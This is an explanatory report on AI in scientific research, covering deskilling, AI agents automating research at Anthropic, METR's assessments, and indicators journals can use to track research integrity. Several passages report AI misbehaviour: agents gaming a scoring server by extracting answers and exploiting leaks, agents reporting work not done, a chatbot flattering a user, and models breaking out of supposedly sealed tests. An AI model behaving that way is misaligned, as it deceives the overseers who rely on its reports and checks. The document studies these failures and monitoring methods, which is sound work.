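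Its main example is the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory behind the 41 supposedly new materials. The lab had publicised a success rate of 71% after less than three weeks of work. An outside reanalysis by Robert Palgrave, a professor of inorganic and materials chemistry, and Leslie Schoop overturned the claim, and *Nature* later published a correction. The episode shows why a field needs people who can interpret the data without the system that produced them, though it doesn't show that the lab's own staff had lost any skill.

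Automation can also leave the important decisions with people. In a 2020 project, a mobile robot ran experiments to improve a light-driven catalyst while the researchers set the limits, interpreted the trends and decided when to change direction. Da Silva and colleagues also recommend software that shows a chemist the proposed steps for making a molecule, so that the chemist can reject any that won't work before the robot starts. Reviewing the steps maintains the chemist's judgement, but probably not their manual laboratory skills.

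Schwartz advises students to consider experimental science because it needs measurements and hands, and expects people to do much of the manual work for the foreseeable future. He is less hopeful about theory. At a careers session for young physicists, he said that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." (Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports the talk.)

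### Understanding, and tools that few people understand

People who have lost a skill may not realise it. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI can give scientists illusions of understanding, which would lead them to produce more research while understanding less. A fluent explanation can make researchers think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also believe they are exploring every promising question when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. And they may treat the AI as neutral, although its training data and designers have shaped it.

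Zaccagnino and colleagues write that in geology, an AI can quickly connect scattered observations into a consistent story that has no tested physical basis. A chatbot also adapts to the user's assumptions, while a colleague with different convictions will keep asking awkward questions. When Schwartz pressed Claude for too long on a hard point, it gave him the answer he seemed to want.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept that scientists have always relied on tools they don't understand, but argue that someone in the scientific community still understands those tools. Few biologists could build a microscope, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. A biologist with a strange image can still ask someone who knows optics, whereas a scientist would have nobody to ask about an AI result that no person understands.

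Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni point out that an AI's record in one area doesn't guarantee its reliability in the next, and that testing it there requires people who can judge the results independently. A critic could still say that reliability is enough, since doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and patients were much better off for it. Heidari and Mohseni agree that society should use treatments that have passed clinical trials, and propose labelling such results "verified but not yet understood" until someone explains them.

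Not every physicist has to be able to derive Schwartz's central formula, but the field seems to need enough people who can, including some who are still young. Departments could check whether they are training such people by giving second-year students several AI-written drafts, some sound and some with an error like the one Schwartz nearly missed, and asking them to find the errors without AI. The sound drafts matter because a student who distrusts every formula is no better at supervising an AI than one who accepts them all.

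## AI agents doing research at AI companies

AI companies have delegated more of their research to AI than most other organisations, so their experience gives an early look at what other fields may face. Their experiments run on computers, they can use their own models before anyone else, and faster research is worth a lot of money to them. Anthropic has published detailed figures about itself and let an outside group examine some of its internal data.

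### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The Decoder put the share above 90% in its headline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies.

The share of code doesn't show how much of the research AI does. A model can produce thousands of lines in an hour, while the decision about which experiment to run may take a person one sentence. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company made the estimate:

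1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

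AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or "collaborated" on over 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The main weakness is that Claude models supplied both the evidence and the ratings. If one model tends to overestimate what AI did, another from the same family may well do the same. Research agents also sometimes report work they have not done, which could have raised the ratings if agents wrote some of the records.

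Even a small bias in the judge's ratings would matter, because the 26% counts only tasks above a certain threshold. If the true degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and the judge rates every task half a standard deviation too high, the true share would be about 13%. This is half the published figure, though still a large rise from under 1%. Researchers could measure the bias by rating a random sample of tasks themselves, as social scientists do to correct AI labels. Outside evaluators could do the same once Anthropic gives them access to its internal data, as it plans to.

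In another internal test, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched or beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to research judgement than writing code is, but it is easier once somebody has chosen the project.

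### How much faster the research goes

Delegating work to AI agents doesn't necessarily speed it up, since people may spend the time they save on fixing the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

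If the earlier pace was 1 and the new one is 2, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

Without AI, the company would still have sped up by a fifth. But the doubling is uncertain: estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. AI also improves most easily on well-defined tasks.

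Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is much better than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

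Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts a reported fourfold gain from one Claude model and asks for more credible measurements. Redwood also disagrees with Anthropic about how much such a gain would matter. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, while Redwood guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough.

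### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The experiment imitated this with a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labelled training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents had to find a way to train the student on those labels so that it outperformed the teacher.

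The score measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the method closed:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the best possible accuracy is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy then scores 0.23, and one with 79.4% scores 0.97.

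Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a task in which the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each copy had its own workspace, and all of them could share findings and code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and let it plan its own work. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the score.

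Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When Wen and colleagues didn't assign starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt progress, because it led agents to run full-scale experiments before using small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

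The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112 hours. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could start from that work and invent new methods. But agent time costs $22 an hour, so it is easy to buy more of it, and the agents' extra hours are also an advantage in practice.

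### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted some of the answers from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones.

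A trick that bypasses the teacher does not help with the original problem, because the teacher stands in for a person who supervises an AI without knowing the right answers. In that situation there would be no correct labels to discover. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But the team could disqualify only the gaming it noticed, none of which it had foreseen.

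Because submissions were unlimited, the agents were also choosing methods by their test scores, as in the best-of-30 example. The fairest check is therefore performance on data not used in the search. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, about double the human baseline for code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The agents' best method therefore did work on other data, though 0.97 overstates how well.

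### From small models to Claude

Both models in the experiment were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using Anthropic's training system. The result was half a point better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the 0.97 method would carry over. The method tested relied on the student model having useful preferences between answers, and the simple question the team used did not elicit these clearly enough from the larger model. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them might work.

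The failure still fits a pattern seen throughout the study, in which agents exploited features of the particular models and datasets they had. Similarly, an agent in a biology lab could find the best analysis for one hospital's scans, only for it to fail on another's. The agents were from early 2026, and newer ones may find methods that transfer better, but only a test in the new setting can show whether a method does.

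### The pressure to delegate

A company that keeps people in charge of every research step risks falling behind one that doesn't. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei argues that the gap between American AI companies is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a company with a three-month lead refuses to delegate research to AI agents, and its closest rival doubles its pace by delegating, the rival catches up in three months. If delegation speeds the rival up by only 1.4 times, catching up takes seven and a half months.

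Anthropic says that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. In June it called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in a way that outsiders could verify. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking both powerful and careful. But 1,386 people at frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

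Events in 2026 made the risk of moving too fast more concrete. Models broke into outside systems during tests because researchers had wrongly assumed the tests were sealed off. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code.

### What companies have promised

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The company also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more capable models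 to alignment and related projects.

A two-week wait gives staff time to find some problems before a new model starts to influence its successors, but it is short for a thorough outside review. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, although METR was studying the whole company's pace, which is a bigger job than testing one model. The wait is voluntary, and Anthropic could drop it if a competitor pulled ahead.

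OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that several companies share a set of limits, with each company promising not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. One suggested measure is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that this one doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably stay within such a limit and still build a much better research agent.

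Amodei wants the law to require testing and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Companies would then have less incentive to skip checks, because their competitors would have to meet the same requirements, at least within one country.

### Whether human review is still enough

People who think human review still suffices can point to the scored experiment, in which Wen and colleagues understood the agents' ideas and spent far less time checking them than they would have spent coming up with them. People also still make many of the important decisions. Owen answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's tests. METR agrees with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

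According to the same review, it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks the company has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs its own successors without people, could be less than a year away and would probably end very badly. He also quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures that reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The date deserves little confidence because the extrapolation rests on a short series of ratings made by Claude, but a company that waits for a precise date may have no time left to prepare.

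A more immediate problem is the amount of work to review. According to The Next Web, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. For example, an engineer might have spent 20 hours a week writing code and five reviewing it (the hours are invented). If Claude now writes all the code and produces four times as much, reviewing it with the same care takes 20 hours. At eight times as much, it takes the whole 40-hour week. Beyond that, the engineer has to read less carefully or let another AI do some of the reviewing.

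Software already selects most of what people at Anthropic see of their agents' activity. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take over 8,000 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to hire them. Most of the flagged transcripts may be harmless, though, and reading a larger random sample first would show whether the hiring is worthwhile.

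It is also getting harder to know which tasks still need close supervision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will produce ideas that people struggle to verify. For now, human review looks adequate for problems like the one Wen and colleagues studied, where a test on new data can expose a bad method. Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems are much less neat. On those, a reviewer has to judge the reasoning without a reliable score.

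Other fields will have fewer reviewers. A university group of three could run nine agents like those in the experiment for about $200 an hour, but it could never hire 200 people to read the agents' work. The group would do better to give the agents problems it can settle with a test chosen in advance.

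## Early indicators a research community can monitor

An early indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the damage appears in retractions or failed replications. Retractions give poor warning because they come late. Invented references in biomedical papers began to rise steeply in mid-2024, but by early 2026 publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers. Journals, conferences, funders and learned societies can collect many early indicators from records they already have.

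### Twelve indicators

Researchers, organisers or companies have measured eight of these indicators at least once. The four with "none yet" as their baseline are proposals.

| Failure | Indicator | Data source | Baseline | What it misses | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Invented references per 10,000 papers | Reference lists matched against databases | 56.9 in early 2026, about 4 in 2023 | Real papers that don't support the claim | Publishers, preprint servers |
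| Verification | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Test manuscripts with known errors | About 30% for people, 30% to 71% for AI tools, on different papers | False alarms | Editors, conference chairs |
| Verification | Share of formalised results whose statement a named person has checked | Notes published with the proof code | None yet | Careless checks | Whoever releases the proofs |
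| Verification | Days from reported error to correction | Dates of reports and notices | None yet | Errors nobody reports | Publishers |
| Incentive | Submissions per active reviewer | Conference or journal records | 1.4 at ICML 2026 | Time and care per review | Organisers |
| Incentive | Papers per public dataset, compared with a forecast | Literature databases | Twice the forecast for nine health datasets in 2025 | Analyses nobody published | Data owners, journals |
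| Incentive | Spread of topics | Titles and abstracts | 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others | What the lost variety was worth | Funders |
| Incentive | Share of reviewers who admit breaking the AI rules | Anonymous survey | 22.5% of ICML reviewers under the ban | People who don't answer or don't admit it | Conference chairs |
| Control | Share of agent-run studies with trace logs | Files submitted with the paper | 38% of 24 agent systems release seeds or logs | Logs nobody reads | Journals, developers |
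| Control | Share of flagged agent transcripts that a person reads | Monitoring records | About 50 in 100,000 at Anthropic | Bad runs the software didn't flag | AI companies, outside evaluators |
| Control | Share of authors who can explain their own analysis | Short interviews with a random sample | None yet | Whether the analysis is right | Journals, universities |
| Control | Unchecked AI claims that later work relies on | Lab records | None yet | Claims nobody recorded | Heads of labs, funders |

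A baseline here is only the last known value, which may already be bad. For example, any baseline above zero for invented references is too high. Most of the baselines are also single measurements, so nobody knows how much they vary from year to year.

Some indicators can mislead even when the data are good. ICML had about 1.4 submissions per reviewer, based on the 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers reported by Kim and colleagues. Because ICML drafts authors as reviewers, this ratio could stay about the same even if submissions doubled. A conference would learn more by counting only reviewers who have reviewed before.

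The figure for trace logs counts systems rather than individual studies, and it depends on one reader's interpretation of the papers. Ding and colleagues had one person code the systems and a second independently label ten of them. The two agreed 90% of the time about which files the developers had released, but only 60% of the time about whether a paper disclosed how its results were selected. The second coder saw only the abstracts, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Still, whether a log is attached is a better measure for an annual count than whether a paper explains its selection of results well enough.

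### Correcting a detector's raw rate

Suppose an AI-text detector flags 12% of a journal's submissions. It catches 90% of AI-written papers, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If t is the true share of AI-written papers, then

0.12 = 0.90 × t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.124

The true share is about 12.4%. It is slightly higher than the flagged share because the AI papers the detector missed outnumber the human papers it wrongly flagged.

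The correction makes a much bigger difference when AI papers are rare. If the detector flags 1.5% of submissions, the same formula gives a true share of 0.56%, and about two thirds of the flags are false. If the false positive rate is instead 0.1%, the true share is about 1.6%, nearly three times as high. A journal with a low flag rate therefore has to know its detector's false positive rate very precisely. It can estimate this rate by running the detector on its own papers from before ChatGPT, and sensitivity by running it on papers known to be written by AI.

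Both estimates go out of date. If authors learn to edit AI text so well that the detector catches only 60% of it, the flagged share falls from 12% to 8.3%, even though just as many papers are AI-written. An editor who still assumes a sensitivity of 90% would report that the true share had dropped to 8.2%.

As with the excess method for invented references, the result describes only the whole group, not individual papers.

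Different measures of the same behaviour can disagree far more than this correction could explain. At ICML 2026, the hidden phrases flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban on AI. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. In a weighted sample of reviews of papers under the ban, the detector Pangram classified 52.2% as human-written and did not classify the other 47.8% that way.

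These three figures measure different things. The hidden phrases catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and used its text. The survey counts reviewers rather than reviews, so someone who polished a sentence in one review counts as much as someone who had a chatbot write all five of their reviews. Fewer than one in ten eligible people answered, and ICML did not invite those it had already caught. Pangram flags reviews that contain some AI wording, along with some that contain none. A conference could see a trend by repeating any one of these measures in the same way each year, but not by comparing one year's survey with another year's detector results.

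### Auditing a random sample

Software can't yet reliably detect many faults, such as when a cited paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it, or when an agent changed the outcome it was supposed to measure without disclosing it. People have to check for these faults, and since they can't check every paper, the journal should select papers at random.

Suppose a careful person checks 300 random papers and finds no faults. If 1% of all the journal's papers were faulty, the chance of getting 300 good ones would be

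0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This is just under 5%, so the journal can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1%. When no faults are found, dividing 3 by the number of papers checked gives the approximate limit, which is 3% for 100 papers and 0.1% for 3,000. One fault among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%.

The limit hardly depends on how many papers the journal publishes. A random sample of 300 papers gives about the same limit for an archive of three million as for a journal with 10,000.

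Mo suggests three levels of checking for agents' work: automatic tests of everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of the most important claims. This is a sensible use of people's time, but whoever calculates the fault rate must keep the random papers separate from the flagged ones. If a journal finds 3 faults in 300 random papers and 40 in 100 flagged papers, its estimated fault rate is 1%, based on the random papers alone. Pooling all 400 would give nearly 11%, which is too high because the software flagged papers that looked suspicious.

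The limit also covers only faults that the checker would have noticed. If the checker misses 70% of faults, finding none in 300 papers is compatible with a true fault rate of up to 3.3%. So the journal needs to know what share of faults its checkers catch.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure how well checkers catch errors is to put errors into a paper and count how many they find. In one study, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that 607 reviewers were asked to take part. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, says that they found 2.58 to 3 of the nine errors on average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials generally found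 between a quarter and a third of such errors, and that training helped little.

Researchers have now run similar tests on AI tools. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI systems on them. The models caught nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting something a reader would need, such as how the main outcome was calculated. On this harder set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system, also built on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6%.

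These results don't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as people, because the *BMJ* reviewers read different papers with different errors, and no human reviewers took Litvak's test. But Litvak had adjusted the errors until the AI missed some, so the comparison isn't clearly biased in the AI's favour. To compare people with AI, a journal has to give both the same papers.

Combining systems helped a good deal. All 11 together caught 93 of Litvak's errors, and six models together caught 83.3% of those planted by Nguyen and colleagues. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges made so many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes do more harm in a vote, where a mistake made by most of the judges becomes the panel's answer, than in a search for errors, where only one judge has to find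 each error.

The drawback of combining systems is the number of comments. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, or 364 per paper. GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 per paper in its best run, and an editor who spent five minutes on each of those 51 would need over four hours per paper. The papers had real faults before Litvak added any, so some of the systems' comments may be correct, but nobody checked. When Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online, most user complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

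A proper test therefore has to measure false alarms too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them for a program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported (83%). The researchers separately tested it on 90 planted mistakes to see what it missed.

The seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (the public plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out selective reporting. A review form could help by asking where the paper gives this information, since answering a question about a missing statement is easier than noticing its absence unprompted.

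Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors and find 60 real ones in the same papers, there may be about

60 / 0.30 = 200

real errors in total, 140 of them still unfound. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. Litvak suggests making the calculation separately for each type of error, which would be better, but it fails for any type that nobody catches because the formula then divides by zero. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the natural kind, and Litvak did not check all 100 by hand, so a few may not even be errors.

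A conference could run such a test without involving every reviewer. If 100 randomly chosen reviewers each read a paper with five planted errors and catch 30% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points. It is somewhat larger if we account for careless reviewers, who tend to miss several errors each. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* also proposes using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers find faults. The organisers should tell reviewers in advance that one of their papers may be a test, and count it towards their workload. They also need to make sure the altered paper can't be published by accident.

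### When a change should trigger action

A rise in an indicator may be due to chance, so the organisers should set the threshold for investigating before they see the results. Suppose a journal checks 300 random papers a year and has usually found a fault in about 1% of them, or three papers. It decides to investigate if it finds eight or more. If the true rate is still 1%, the journal will reach that threshold by chance in only about one year in 80. If the rate has tripled to 3%, it will reach the threshold about two times in three, and if the rate has risen to 5%, it will almost certainly do so.

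A small journal's audit will usually miss a doubling in the rate of the problem it checks for. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the journal would have to check about 2,300 papers in each of the two years it compares. A small journal can't check that many, so it shouldn't treat an uneventful audit as proof that nothing has changed.

Monitoring more indicators also produces more false alarms. If each of twelve independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 46%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 11%. This is a good reason to set strict triggers, or to respond to a first alarm only by collecting more data.

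The right trigger also depends on the response it sets off. Weak evidence is enough to justify checking another 300 papers, which takes little effort and harms nobody, but closing a public dataset needs much stronger evidence because it affects thousands of honest users. The "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires for a ban is a reasonable standard for punishing a person, but a journal that waited for it before looking into a rising average would act far too late.

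Sabine Kleinert, who leads the *Lancet* journals' work on research integrity, told 林 (2026) in the interview *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* that the journals reject a paper with inappropriate invented references even if they had initially accepted it. If the problem is common, they may also contact the authors' institution and recommend better teaching about AI. Kleinert would like publishers to agree on how to handle such cases, which would also make their figures easier to compare.

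### How people game indicators

Once an indicator affects someone's reputation or income, that person has a reason to improve the number by the easiest means available. A conference can lower its submissions per reviewer by inviting unqualified reviewers. A publisher can shorten its correction times by closing difficult cases quickly without correcting anything. An author can attach a trace log of several thousand steps, knowing no reviewer will read it. If survey respondents suspect their answers will lead to stricter rules, fewer will admit to breaking the current ones.

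Traps also become less useful over time. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the hidden phrases but called them "already obsolete". Litvak released the planted errors along with the papers and concedes that this particular test is no longer useful as a result. The method can be reused, because anyone can choose ten new papers and plant new errors.

An indicator can also improve without anyone gaming it or checking more carefully. If invented references disappear because chatbots get better at searching, authors may still be opening no more of the papers they cite than before. Journals could then switch to a harder test, such as checking whether ten randomly chosen references from each audited paper support the sentences that cite them.

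The databases used to calculate an indicator may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that more and more invented references have their own Google Scholar entries, so a checker that accepts these entries as proof that a reference is real could count fewer fakes even as their number grows.

The best protection against cheating on these indicators is to keep part of the measurement secret until it is over. A journal can publish its method and yearly results without revealing which papers it will audit or which errors it has planted. Journals can also report indicators in pairs that are hard to improve together by cheating. For instance, they could report correction times beside the share of closed cases in which an outside expert agrees with the decision. Funders should avoid ranking individual labs by any of these numbers, since a lab that reports its own errors would look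 worse than one that hides them.

### Records that make the counting cheaper

The control indicators are the hardest to collect today because few labs keep suitable records. Several recent proposals would change that, differing mainly in whether they record an agent's actions, the support for each claim, or what nobody has checked yet.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes a working example of the simplest kind of indicator, a record of what the agent did. The agent commits its plans to the record before running the experiments that use them. The record also includes every human input, every request to an AI model with its cost, and a note on whether each claim was exploratory. Nobody is supposed to change existing entries, only add new ones. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI. The local computing ran on one laptop,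 so an ordinary lab could keep a similar record.

A reviewer could run that one command instead of reading thousands of steps. If the numbers match, they come from the stored files, so this check would expose many of the misattributed results that agents produce. The experiment behind the files could still be badly designed. The agent also keeps the record itself, and agents have proved unreliable at documenting their own work.

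Other proposals focus on the links between claims and evidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that every research agent should produce at least a map from each claim to the files that support it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year plan for the field, has the same goal and adds automatic checks of citations and results at submission, as well as measures of how much an agent's results vary from run to run. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also proposes tracking whether authors make the changes they promise to reviewers, citing evidence from the ICLR 2025 conference that they don't always do so. The share of promised changes that authors make would be a good indicator because a program could compare the two versions of a paper and leave only the unclear cases to a person.

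*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as the checking that someone still has to do before others can rely on a result, which may well be correct. Even a wild, untested idea in a notebook creates no debt until someone uses it to design an experiment or support another claim.

Their method maps the connections between a project's questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map shows whether a person or an AI contributed each item, who has checked it and what depends on it. At points they call decision gates, work stops until either someone has checked the items that the next stage needs or a named person has accepted the risk. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the map shows which results to recheck.

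One proposal is to measure verification debt by the number of unchecked items, their age, how much harm an error would do, how many layers of later work depend on them, and how long they take to resolve. The number of items alone could be very misleading. A lab might have ten unchecked claims, of which nine are side remarks and the tenth is a data-exclusion rule that 25 later results depend on. The lab could check the nine side remarks in an afternoon and cut its count by 90% without making any of the 25 results more reliable. A lab that can track only one number should therefore count the results that depend on something unchecked.

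Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such maps improve research. They propose comparing AI-assisted projects that use a map with ones that don't, including the time spent maintaining the map. They also warn that a neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a tick beside a claim may stand for a very superficial check. Planting errors in some claims could test how thorough the checks are. If a lab ticks off the false claims, its record of checks is weak evidence that its other claims are correct.

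A map could also structure the interviews in which authors explain their own analysis. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that doctoral thesis examiners ask why the student went ahead at a particular gate, and how the conclusion would change if a supporting claim were wrong. A journal could ask a random sample of authors the same two questions. For a large collaboration, it should ask the team, since no single member understands every part.

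### Privacy and working hours

An agent's detailed log may expose things that outsiders have no right to see, such as patients' data, an unpublished idea or a researcher's blunt remarks about a colleague. One solution is to hide the contents of a step but keep a record that it took place. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents software for packaging and sharing research sessions, describes this as part of the proposal for mapping claims to evidence. A reviewer could then see that an agent tried 30 variants of an analysis without seeing any patient's record. Celik and Al-Hashimi also think that reviewers need the main claims and what they depend on, not every prompt.

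Surveys and interviews carry risks for the people who take part. In a small field, a respondent's career stage and subject may identify them, so organisers should publish results only for large groups. In an interview, an author who is nervous or speaking a second language may explain a sound analysis badly. Journals could accept written answers or let authors use their own language. They should never publish individual results.

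The work itself is manageable for a large organisation. Suppose a conference spends half an hour on each of 300 audited papers, has two people interview each of 100 authors for half an hour, and asks 100 reviewers to spend four hours each on a paper with planted errors. That comes to 150 + 100 + 400 = 650 hours. Reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for ICML's main track in 2026. If each review took four hours, reviewing took over 360,000 hours, and the three tests together would add less than 0.2% to that.

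A small journal has fewer people and may publish fewer than 300 papers a year, but it can share the work with other journals. If ten journals of similar size each check 30 randomly chosen papers and find no faults, the rate across all ten is probably below 1%. This takes each journal about 15 hours.
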